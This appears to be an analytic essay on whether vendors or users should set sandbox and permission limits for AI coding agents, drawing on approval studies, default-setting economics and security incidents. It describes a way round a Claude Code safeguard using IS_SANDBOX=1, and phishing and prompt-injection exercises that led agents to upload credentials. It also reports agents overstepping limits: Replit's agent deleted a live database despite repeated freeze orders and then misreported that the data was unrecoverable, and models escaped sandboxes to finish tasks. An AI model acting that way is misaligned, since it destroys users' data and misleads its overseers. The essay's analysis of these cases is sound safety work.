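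An agent's vendor could gain similar power. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. The index may improve security, but it also lets OpenAI decide what the agent can find. Because users can switch to live search, they don't have to trust OpenAI to treat its competitors fairly, as they would if they couldn't change the setting.

Lock-in is a smaller worry, but it already affects users. The six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared accept custom command rules in different forms. Codex matches the beginning of a command, Claude Code uses wildcards, and Gemini CLI uses a more complex pattern language. A user who has spent months refining rules for one agent has to rewrite them to switch to another.

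A vendor also has little reason to protect users from itself. Some users would rather keep private data off its servers, but only one of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed addressed this concern. A vendor that sells more when its agents do more has a reason to loosen limits. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it advertised that agents could work for longer and that business customers who used it produced about 25% more proposed code changes. The case for user control therefore includes the power to tighten limits, which ChatGPT's agent mode did not offer.

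Critics thought Zittrain's fears were exaggerated. The technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front replied that computing had kept getting more innovative and even more open. OpenClaw supports both sides to some extent. It shows that the lockdown Zittrain feared is far from complete, and it could spread as it did because personal computers still run what their owners install.

Zittrain suggested a compromise in which each computer would have a "green" mode that runs only approved programs and a "red" mode that stays open for experiments. The Laboratorium's *Zittrain vs. Zittrain* (2011) noted that he later seemed to doubt the idea, fearing that it would be a step towards full lockdown. Agent users face the same risk if a vendor offers a protected mode and later removes the open one.

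This premise still holds, but it covers only what belongs to the user. The developer's work laptop belongs to her employer, which may set limits on it. Her agent also acts on cloud services that belong to other people. And Mill's principle doesn't protect her choice if it harms somebody else.

### An expert with a disposable machine

Fixed limits are hardest to defend when an expert runs an agent in a virtual machine that she is about to delete. If the machine holds a copy of a public project and no passwords, and can connect only to the service that runs the model, the worst the agent can do is ruin the copy. A rule that makes the agent ask before deleting files slows her down without protecting anyone.

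*Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed* (2026) describes a developer who ran into such a limit while running Claude Code in Docker containers. The developer wanted to turn off its approval prompts. Containers typically run programs as root, the account with full control of a system, and Claude Code won't start as root with the prompts turned off. The rule makes sense on an ordinary computer, but here the agent would control only a throwaway environment. The developer got around it by setting a variable, IS_SANDBOX=1, which marks the environment as a sandbox.

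Anthropic evidently accepts the reasoning, since its documentation says Claude Code skips the check inside a recognised sandbox. Docker, which makes the container software, goes further, and its sandbox product starts Claude Code in bypass mode by default. That product uses a small virtual machine, and Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest form of separation.

But few disposable machines are as sealed as the one in the example. The same developer found that a new branch had inherited the project's main branch as the destination for pushed changes. When the developer pushed from a graphical program, the changes went to the main branch without a warning. An agent with the same access could have made the same mistake, and deleting the container would not have undone it. OpenAI also warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's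 Codex credentials.

The vendor can't easily tell whether a machine is a sandbox. Setting IS_SANDBOX=1 only tells the vendor that the user says it is, and someone could copy the line from a web page and run it on a laptop full of family photos. That is a good reason to make the override hard to trigger by accident. But refusing to allow it at all would restrict an expert because of other people's mistakes, without protecting anything on her own machine.

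The case is strong enough to show that vendors should sometimes offer an override. It has little bearing on the default setting, because anyone who can build a disposable machine can also change a default. The case, together with the variety of tasks, the drawbacks of tight limits and people's rights over their own property, supports giving users an override when only their own belongings are at stake. The stronger conclusion that users should set the limit themselves also requires that they judge risks well and bear most of the losses. Those two premises depend on evidence about the decisions users make and the people their agents harm.

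## How well users judge and set limits

Users approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users had accepted roughly 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on the company's data. These rates suggest but don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

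But a careful user would also approve nearly everything, because most of what an agent asks for is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A user who judges every request correctly approves 99% of them, and a user who never looks approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, also approved about 99% of requests in the company's illustration.

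Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single requests. This gap doesn't prove that people read plans more closely, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for a better one.

Anthropic also found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary don't need the user's approval. So most of the earlier prompts were for actions that a boundary could have covered.

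Experienced users of Claude Code choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's February 2026 research found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic says part of the rise may come from people setting up the product the way they like it, since Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time (*measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

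Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched to watching the whole task and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that has misunderstood a bug, but it is much less useful against an upload of credentials, which may finish in a second. Anthropic also doubts that this approach will keep working, because users have to notice the problem first, and that gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

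### What happens when a request is dangerous

To find out whether users notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. By subtraction, the testers stopped only six that the classifier missed.

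The study also provides the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with agents. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands at the beginning of a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Even at the beginning of a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so they would still have missed most of them if the agent had asked less often.

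Anthropic again had an interest in the result, and the testers had little to lose. A developer with their own cloud credentials on the laptop might check commands more carefully. Many people would probably still miss a dangerous command, because the gap is so large and anyone who read the commands could easily recognise the dangerous ones.

Data from real sessions point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for further review, severe unintended harm was found in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

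### How much depends on the prompt

A user can read a prompt closely and still learn nothing from it, as with the routine build command that ran a malicious script. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports they analysed.

Sometimes the problem lies in a step before the action the user is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

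Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done reduced it to 33%. The fourth kind contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw it approved 24%.

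Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final drop from 33% to 24% could be chance. The median decision time also rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the last one, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. Users can't spend half a minute on each question if an agent asks dozens an hour.

Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Every other request their volunteers saw was unsafe, which probably made them more suspicious than a real user would be. Even so, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best prompt. The vendor usually designs the prompt, so how well a user judges depends partly on the vendor, even when the user has the final say.

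### When people write their own rules

Users could write rules in advance instead of answering repeated prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and sending invitations. Eleven actions were part of the task. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant tried to buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, phone the airport, permanently delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

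The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight, all of them part of the task, and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

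| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts people received but did not reliably save them time.

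The rules were weak because most of them only put the decision off. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Nearly half the group chose "ask" for all four categories. When asked, people usually said yes. Participants approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Approval fatigue doesn't explain this well, because the people who answered the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, yet they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Part of that gap arises because the strictest people had already blocked some actions with "never" rules, so they weren't asked about them. But if we count every overreach action, including the ones that rules blocked, 60%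 still went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the other. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the limits were already taken care of, but the experiment can't establish that.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. "Overreach" means that the task didn't require the action, and a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance once somebody offers it. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about the call to the airport approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. People in the rules group later received 56 prompts about actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but an earlier "never" was a poor guide to what they would do.

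Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, the rules group no less than the others. A user may therefore be satisfied with weak settings.

The study has several weaknesses. It was a simulation in which nobody could lose money or data, and the categories were broad enough that "ask" was often a sensible answer. Yan is also its only author. The most serious problem is that Yan assigned people to the three groups at random at first, but then recruited more for the rules group alone to even up the numbers. Without the later recruits, the rules group had only 16 people, though it still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything. The experiment also compares complete designs, so it doesn't show that writing your own rules is harmful in itself.

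Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories like these, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The participants' results don't include these errors, because Yan had sorted their 18 actions by hand.

### How developers supervise agents

Many developers often approve some agent actions without close review, even though they can read commands and know what a leaked key can do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them daily. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough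 to be chance.

Being careful about code doesn't seem to make people careful about actions. An agent's code stays in the project, where the developer can compare it with the previous version, but a command that reads a secret file may leave no trace there. Respondents who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests for sensitive files, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

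Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, but the result suggests that warnings alone may not be enough.

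The survey also suggests that the limits users set depend a good deal on their habits, which matters if the right limit depends on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. The kind of work explained 2% of the variation in their answers, while differences between developers explained 28%. The other 70% may partly reflect developers adjusting to each task in their own way, so the survey doesn't rule out careful tailoring. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

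These findings are all self-reported. Approving without close review can also be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues point out. A developer who has seen the same test command forty times today doesn't need to study it again. The share of people who often approved without looking was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet and connected services (36%). People seem to pay closer attention to requests that sound dangerous, but leaking a sensitive file usually requires network access too.

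Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people decide whether to approve an agent's requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of those 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

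Most respondents used sensible shortcuts. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read than write. That preference makes sense for avoiding a deleted project but is a poor guide to leaks, because the attack in Anthropic's internal exercise began by reading a file of cloud credentials. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but users may not be able to tell from a request to read a folder that it contains a key.

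After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and it changed others too. The agent stayed inside its limit, which was wider than the task needed.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" twenty times may trust the command, or may be rushing to meet a deadline. Software that learns from those clicks could make a permission permanent when the user gave it only because they were tired or rushed. Users can also do this themselves, and 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or ticked "Do not ask again" at least once.

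### Who uses a sandbox

A sandbox would spare people many of these decisions, but only if someone turns it on. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people while building a sandbox for coding agents. Of the 68 who used such agents, 26 ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35, or about half, never had.

Of those 35, who could give more than one reason, 21 said they had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Someone who considers a sandbox and rejects it has set a limit, but most of these people hadn't decided anything, so in effect the vendor set their limits by default.

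This was an informal student project with a small sample, drawn largely from the author's network and university. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis thinks sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary developers. But seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient, so some of the people who had "never used" a sandbox may have been working inside one.

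People who had tried a sandbox complained mostly about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files with the rest of the computer. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. For them at least, the effort was small, and a default sandbox would have spared them that effort.

### Experts and lay users, rules and prompts

Nobody has given experts and lay users the same test. Anthropic expects developers, unlike Cowork's office workers, to be able to judge a terminal command. Developers have the knowledge, but the surveys suggest that they often don't apply it. Lay people in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. But the lay people read descriptions in plain language, and seven of their 18 requests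 were overreach, whereas the testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, so the results don't show that lay people are better judges. How a prompt is worded and how rare the danger is may matter as much as expertise.

Experts have a clearer advantage away from the prompt. They can build a sandbox, create a key with narrow permissions, or restore an earlier version of a project. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 57% watched the output and intervened when necessary. A non-expert who has connected an agent to her email and bank account has few of these options, so her protection depends much more on the default settings and the questions the agent asks.

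Answering a prompt and setting a rule are also different skills. A user answering a prompt can see details such as the recipient and the amount, but she has been interrupted and wants to get back to work. If she sets a rule instead, she avoids later interruptions but has to predict which actions it will cover. Developers often write rules to stop the prompts, and those rules tend to be far too broad, as the Claude Code and Codex figures showed. Yan's participants weren't facing prompts when they wrote their rules, and most of them put the decision off.

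The few "never" rules in Yan's experiment worked best where the task needed nothing from the banned category. Ten participants chose "never" for private information, which the task did not require. Their rules blocked 20 overreach actions and no needed ones. The other six "never" rules covered spending, sending and deleting, each of which included both wanted and unwanted actions. Those rules blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 that the task needed. Private information was the only category that participants could have banned without blocking needed actions, but they had no way of knowing that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

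## The argument for isolation set by the vendor

Supporters of isolation set by the vendor argue that it saves effort, because a vendor can build a sandbox once, while a million users would each have to learn how to set one up. They add that the vendor sees how agents fail across all its users and that most people keep a product's default settings. They also point out that an enforced limit works whether the problem comes from a careless user, a model's mistake or an attacker. They conclude that the vendor should isolate the agent before anyone runs it.

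The harder question is whether any of these premises justifies a fixed limit and not just a protective default.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The point about cost comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and the measures people take to avoid them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, describes the book's influential shortcut, which is to find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party legally responsible. Many writers now call this party the "least-cost avoider". The Federalist Society gives the example of a factory whose pollution makes it hard for a household to live nearby. The factory is the least-cost avoider if it can clean up for less than it would cost the household to move, and the household is if moving is cheaper.

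The developer with cloud credentials on her laptop could protect them herself, but she would have to find out that the agent's commands can read the credentials file, look up the right setting and test it. The vendor could hide the usual credential folders for all users in one release. Microsoft makes a similar point about seat belts. In the early 1960s, drivers who wanted one could buy the webbing and a buckle and work out where to drill the holes, but almost nobody did.

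According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic studies tend to find that AI developers are the least-cost avoiders. Those studies are about liability for harm caused by AI, which is a broader question than who should configure a sandbox, and the answer can depend on the type of harm. For example, an agent's vendor can't reduce a cloud key's permissions, but the cloud company and the employer of the developer using the agent can.

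Users also decide how much risk to create. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) explains that economic models of accident law consider both how much of a risky activity people do and how carefully they do it. A vendor can make each session safer, but the user decides whether to run one agent or twenty, and whether to connect them to her bank.

Posner's main complaint was that Calabresi condemned the existing negligence rules without studying how they worked in practice. Anyone who calls the vendor the least-cost avoider without counting what users lose because of its limits is open to the same complaint.

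### A sum for a million users

To compare the costs, suppose an agent has a million users and the vendor can build a sandbox for $5 million. If users had to set up their own, each would spend $20 worth of time. One user in five needs wider access than the vendor's sandbox allows. Changing the default would cost each of these 200,000 people $10, but if they couldn't change it, each would lose $100 of value.

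| Arrangement | Cost of the sandbox | Cost to users who need wider access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users set up their own | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| Vendor's default, which users can change | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Vendor's fixed limit | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |

The default is by far the cheapest, and the fixed limit costs more than having every user configure their own limits. The fixed limit would be cheaper than self-configuration only if it cost each affected user less than $75, or if fewer than 15% of users needed wider access.

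The $10 figure could easily be wrong. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found that a switching cost of about $250 best explained how workers responded to default pension contributions. Changing an agent's settings is surely easier. But if it felt just as costly, people who stood to gain only $100 wouldn't bother. They would lose the $100 instead, and the total would be $25 million, the same as under the fixed limit. An override is worth very little if users can't find it or are afraid to touch it.

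The sum also leaves out accidents, which Calabresi wanted to reduce too, and the three arrangements aren't equally safe. Many users who are left to build a sandbox never do, and those who loosen a default lose some of its protection. In this example the fixed limit costs $18 million more than the default, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $18 million more harm. If one in a thousand of the people who loosened the default suffered a serious loss, those 200 losses would have to average at least $90,000 to make up the difference.

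Few people would lose that much from a deleted project, but a company could if its customer database leaked, especially if we count its customers' losses. The numbers therefore generally support a default, and support a fixed limit only for actions that hardly anyone needs or that could do enormous damage.

### Whether people keep the default

A default protects people only if they leave it on. Columbia Business School describes a review of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, in which people chose an option about 27% more often when it was preselected. The effect varied a good deal between studies. Several found no clear effect, and two found the opposite.

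The effect can also fade. Choukhmane found that automatic enrolment in pension plans, a famous success for defaults, had a large effect on saving after one year but only a modest one after three. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought*, reached a similar conclusion about US workplace plans. Many employees opted out of automatic increases in their contributions, and many who changed jobs withdrew their savings.

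Microsoft has better evidence on security settings from its attempts to get business customers to use multifactor authentication (an extra check at login, such as a code sent to a phone). In 2017, 0.7% of active users had it. Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018, and a year later the figure was 1.8%. In 2019 Microsoft began switching it on by default for new customer organisations, and more than 80% of them left it on. It later did the same for existing customers, and more than 94% kept it. Organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than those without.

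These are Microsoft's own figures, and the comparisons aren't experiments. The existing customers were often small organisations that had never changed their security settings, so unsurprisingly they kept the new ones. Still, making the check the default had a large effect after making it free had barely changed anything.

Microsoft has since removed some of the choice. It says that from December 2024, people in new organisations that used the defaults could no longer delay registering for the check by 14 days. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reported that by April 2025, Microsoft also required the check whenever an administrator signed in to its main cloud management sites. A fixed limit is better on balance in cases like this, because someone who steals an administrator account can do enormous damage and few administrators have a good reason to skip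 the check.

Defaults can also change what attackers do. Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents, in a series of changes from late 2021. By July 2022, criminals' use of malicious macros had fallen by 66%, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite*. A year after the main block, criminals had almost stopped using macros, but Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* reported that they were trying other methods faster than ever.

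Agent users may be less willing to keep a default than Microsoft's customers were, because a login check delays work by a few seconds, while a sandbox can stop the task. Most Claude Code users had bypassed or silenced its approval prompts at least once. Anthropic adds that the share who had written their own rules for allowing commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. People seem to keep protective defaults that rarely interrupt them and remove those that often do. The share of Codex users who leave its sandbox on would be better evidence than the comparison with either Microsoft's login checks or Claude Code's prompts.

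### What the vendor can see

The vendor can learn about thousands of bad commands that developers approved, while each developer learns only about her own mistakes, if she notices them. Anthropic found approval fatigue by counting answers to approval prompts across its users, a pattern no single user could have measured.

Vendors also receive reports from security researchers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic learned of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Even careful users were exposed, because the code could run before they answered the question about trust. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust it. Users who installed the updates got the protection without having to know about the flaws.

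But the vendor doesn't see everything. Anthropic notes that if planted text makes an agent send data out through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A vendor may also know about a problem and still leave the safest setting off, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's sandbox.

### When the user gives the dangerous instruction

Anthropic's phishing exercise succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences inside the model are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but in this exercise the employee had pasted in the instructions himself, so there was no departure to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

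A limit on network access would have stopped the upload, and a limit on file access would have kept the agent from reading the credentials. Both limits work even if nobody recognises the trick. The 25 runs all used one prompt, so we can't estimate from them how often such tricks work in general, but a single success is enough to expose the credentials.

The prompt stayed dangerous afterwards because some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, where staff had shared it for discussion. When someone pointed this out, staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

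Models resist instructions from strangers much better, though not perfectly. In a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. A working network block doesn't become easier to get past with repeated attempts.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with enforced ones on four coding agents. A file of rules worked only as advice, and its effect depended on which agent read it. Agents tried to cross the enforced boundaries in 5 of 90 steps, and the software blocked every attempt. The study was small, and one agent made all five attempts. A setup mistake also left the enforced boundary in place during runs meant to go without it, so the study can't show how often agents would have crossed if nothing had stopped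 them.

Engineers at Microsoft reached the same view after running an agent on live cloud systems for a year. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, because someone tricks it or because it makes a mistake. They add that an agent is one action away from bypassing any control it can inspect or influence, so the control needs to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

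All this supports enforced limits, but it doesn't show who should set them. A virtual machine the employee built himself would have protected the keys just as well, as long as he kept the keys out of it. The vendor's advantage is that it can set the limit before the user knows he needs one.

A default might not have been enough, because someone who can be talked into pasting a prompt would probably switch off a sandbox if asked. Protecting him requires a limit he can't change, but his employer could set it instead of the vendor. Anthropic recommends something similar for users who lack the expertise to judge an exception, saying that administrators should set a boundary that is "absolute and always-on".

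Enforced limits can fail too. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so a limit holds "whatever the agent tries" only if the vendor or other builder implemented it well.

### Replit's live databases

Replit runs a service on which people build and publish apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The SaaStr team had repeatedly told the agent to stop making changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly said that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back.

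SaaStr's account shows that the sandbox configuration Wang and colleagues blamed was Replit's. At the time, an app on Replit used the same database for testing and live data. SaaStr's team hadn't realised this, and says Replit's design gave them no way to enforce a freeze on changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Within days, the company began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, a change he said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. In Calabresi's terms, Replit was the least-cost avoider because it could make the change once for everyone, while its customers didn't know about the danger and couldn't have removed it.

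According to Replit, the agent now cannot modify the live database and can view live data only through a read-only copy. The app's owner can still edit the live data by hand after switching editing on. Replit has therefore fixed the limit for the agent but left the owner her own access, which makes the limit much less of a burden on her. She loses some convenience, but she can still correct a customer's record herself.

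The agent can still put live data at risk by changing the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, because publishing the app applies the same change to the live database. Replit warns the owner about changes that could delete data and waits for her approval, so at that point she again relies on an approval prompt for protection.

Some customers wanted the old arrangement back. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepts the reasons for separating the databases but calls it "honestly a little annoying" for an app that changes constantly. Other users replied with possible workarounds, which suggests that even a fixed limit may not stop a determined user. The inconvenience is minor compared with a deleted database, but it still counts when weighing the benefits of isolation against its drawbacks.

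Replit's case also counts against vendors to some extent. The company created the danger by giving its agent access to live data, and it introduced the separation only after a customer's loss became public.

### When the vendor's boundary fails

In its account of its own failures, Anthropic warns other vendors that the weakest part of a system is usually the part they built themselves. The standard isolation software in its products, which had already survived years of attacks by skilled people, held up. A new network filter that Anthropic had written itself failed when an agent uploaded documents to an attacker's account.

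Vendors and users can both learn from this by using well-tested parts wherever possible. A developer who runs an agent inside an ordinary virtual machine may be safer than one who relies on a vendor's new filter. But users who write their own filters would probably do worse than Anthropic.

When many people rely on the same boundary, they also share its flaws. If a million users build their own sandboxes and 1% of these fail each year, about 10,000 people are exposed every year. If they all use one vendor's sandbox, and it has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the average number exposed per year is the same, but a failure exposes all million at once. Attackers also have more reason to look for a flaw that opens a million computers than for a flaw that opens only one.

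The vendor can fix the flaw on all those computers with one update, as long as it learns of the flaw before attackers use it. Publishing the code helps the vendor learn of flaws sooner. Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can check it for mistakes.

A boundary can also cause trouble when it works as intended. Many companies run security software that monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they found that the virtual machine containing the agent also kept this software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of what the agent did, but acknowledges that reading them afterwards doesn't replace live monitoring. A bank that has to monitor every computer may prefer weaker isolation that allows live monitoring, and Anthropic can't make that judgment for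 it.

Anthropic itself advises matching the strength of the isolation to how well users can judge what the agent is about to do. It regards both too much friction for experts and too much trust in people who can't read a command as failures. A single fixed limit would be wrong for one of these groups.

### What vendors gain from wider access

Vendors also have commercial reasons to give agents more access. In May 2026, Anthropic, which sells agents, wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That access had since become routine, and its developers were more productive. The company argued, perhaps correctly, that the growing disadvantage of not using agents now tips the balance "heavily toward adoption", as long as vendors can make them safe.

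Customers who find a limit annoying tend to complain, while those it protects may never know it did. In July 2022, for example, Microsoft lifted its block on macros after some customers complained. The Record reported that security experts objected loudly, and Microsoft soon restored the block. Without those objections, the customers who complained might have decided the setting for everyone else.

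Good boundaries can be profitable too. Mehta and Agarwal point out that if a person has to approve every meaningful action, the agent hasn't saved them the work of running the system. A sandbox lets the agent work alone, and Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code for that purpose. Microsoft's customer retention rose by more than 5% after it made stronger login checks compulsory for consumer accounts in 2013, though many of its teams had feared that users would hate the checks. Vendors also sometimes give up revenue for safety. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great.

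These incentives favour protections that customers hardly notice over those that get in their way. Claude Code's defaults fit this pattern. In May 2026, Anthropic described the classifier in auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". The classifier blocked only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it missed about 17% of the actions in which the agent went too far. Three months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default and left the sandbox off.

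## Harm to shared systems and outsiders

A user can accept a risk only on her own behalf. If her agent leaks a customer database, the people in it are harmed too, and nobody asked for their consent, so Mill's principle doesn't cover that risk.

### The user's sum and everyone's sum

Suppose the developer with cloud credentials on her laptop is deciding whether to open her agent's network access. The time it would save is worth 100 to her. Her own expected losses (the size of each possible loss times its probability) come to 30. Expected losses to other people come to 120, mostly because leaked keys could expose her employer's customer records.

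A user who opens the network gains 100 and loses 30, so she is 70 better off and chooses to open it. But others lose 120, so the overall result is a loss of 50 (100 − 30 − 120).

She has judged the risk correctly. She could be far better at spotting danger than the people in the approval studies and still make this choice, so clearer prompts and more training wouldn't change it. Her tolerance for risk affects how much she minds the 30, but the 120 falls on other people, and she isn't entitled to accept it on their behalf.

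She would keep the network closed only if she had to pay for more than 70 of the 120 in outside harm, or about 58%. In principle the outsiders could pay her to keep it closed, since any sum between 70 and 120 would leave both sides better off. But there may be thousands of them, and they don't know the agent exists.

If the expected loss to others were 40, the user would be right to open the network, because doing so would be worth 30 overall and a rule against it would waste that. Whether a limit is justified therefore depends on how large the expected loss is, not just on whether an outsider could get hurt. Real figures would be hard to collect, because people whose data leaks often never learn where the leak began.

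Economists had studied this problem in computer security long before agents existed. In their 2006 article *The Economics of Information Security*, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses when protection fails. One example is home computers that attackers take over and use to flood other people's websites with traffic. The owners may hardly notice, and they have little reason to spend money protecting strangers. A developer who leaves her agent's network access open has similarly little reason to protect outsiders.

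### The vendor's sum

The vendor would not necessarily choose better. Suppose wide network access brings the vendor 10 in extra subscription revenue. That money comes out of the user's gain, so the overall loss is still 50. A vendor that bears none of the 120 in harm will also open the network. It may know far more than the user about how agents fail, and could even know that the 120 is accurate, but it would have no financial reason to act on that knowledge.

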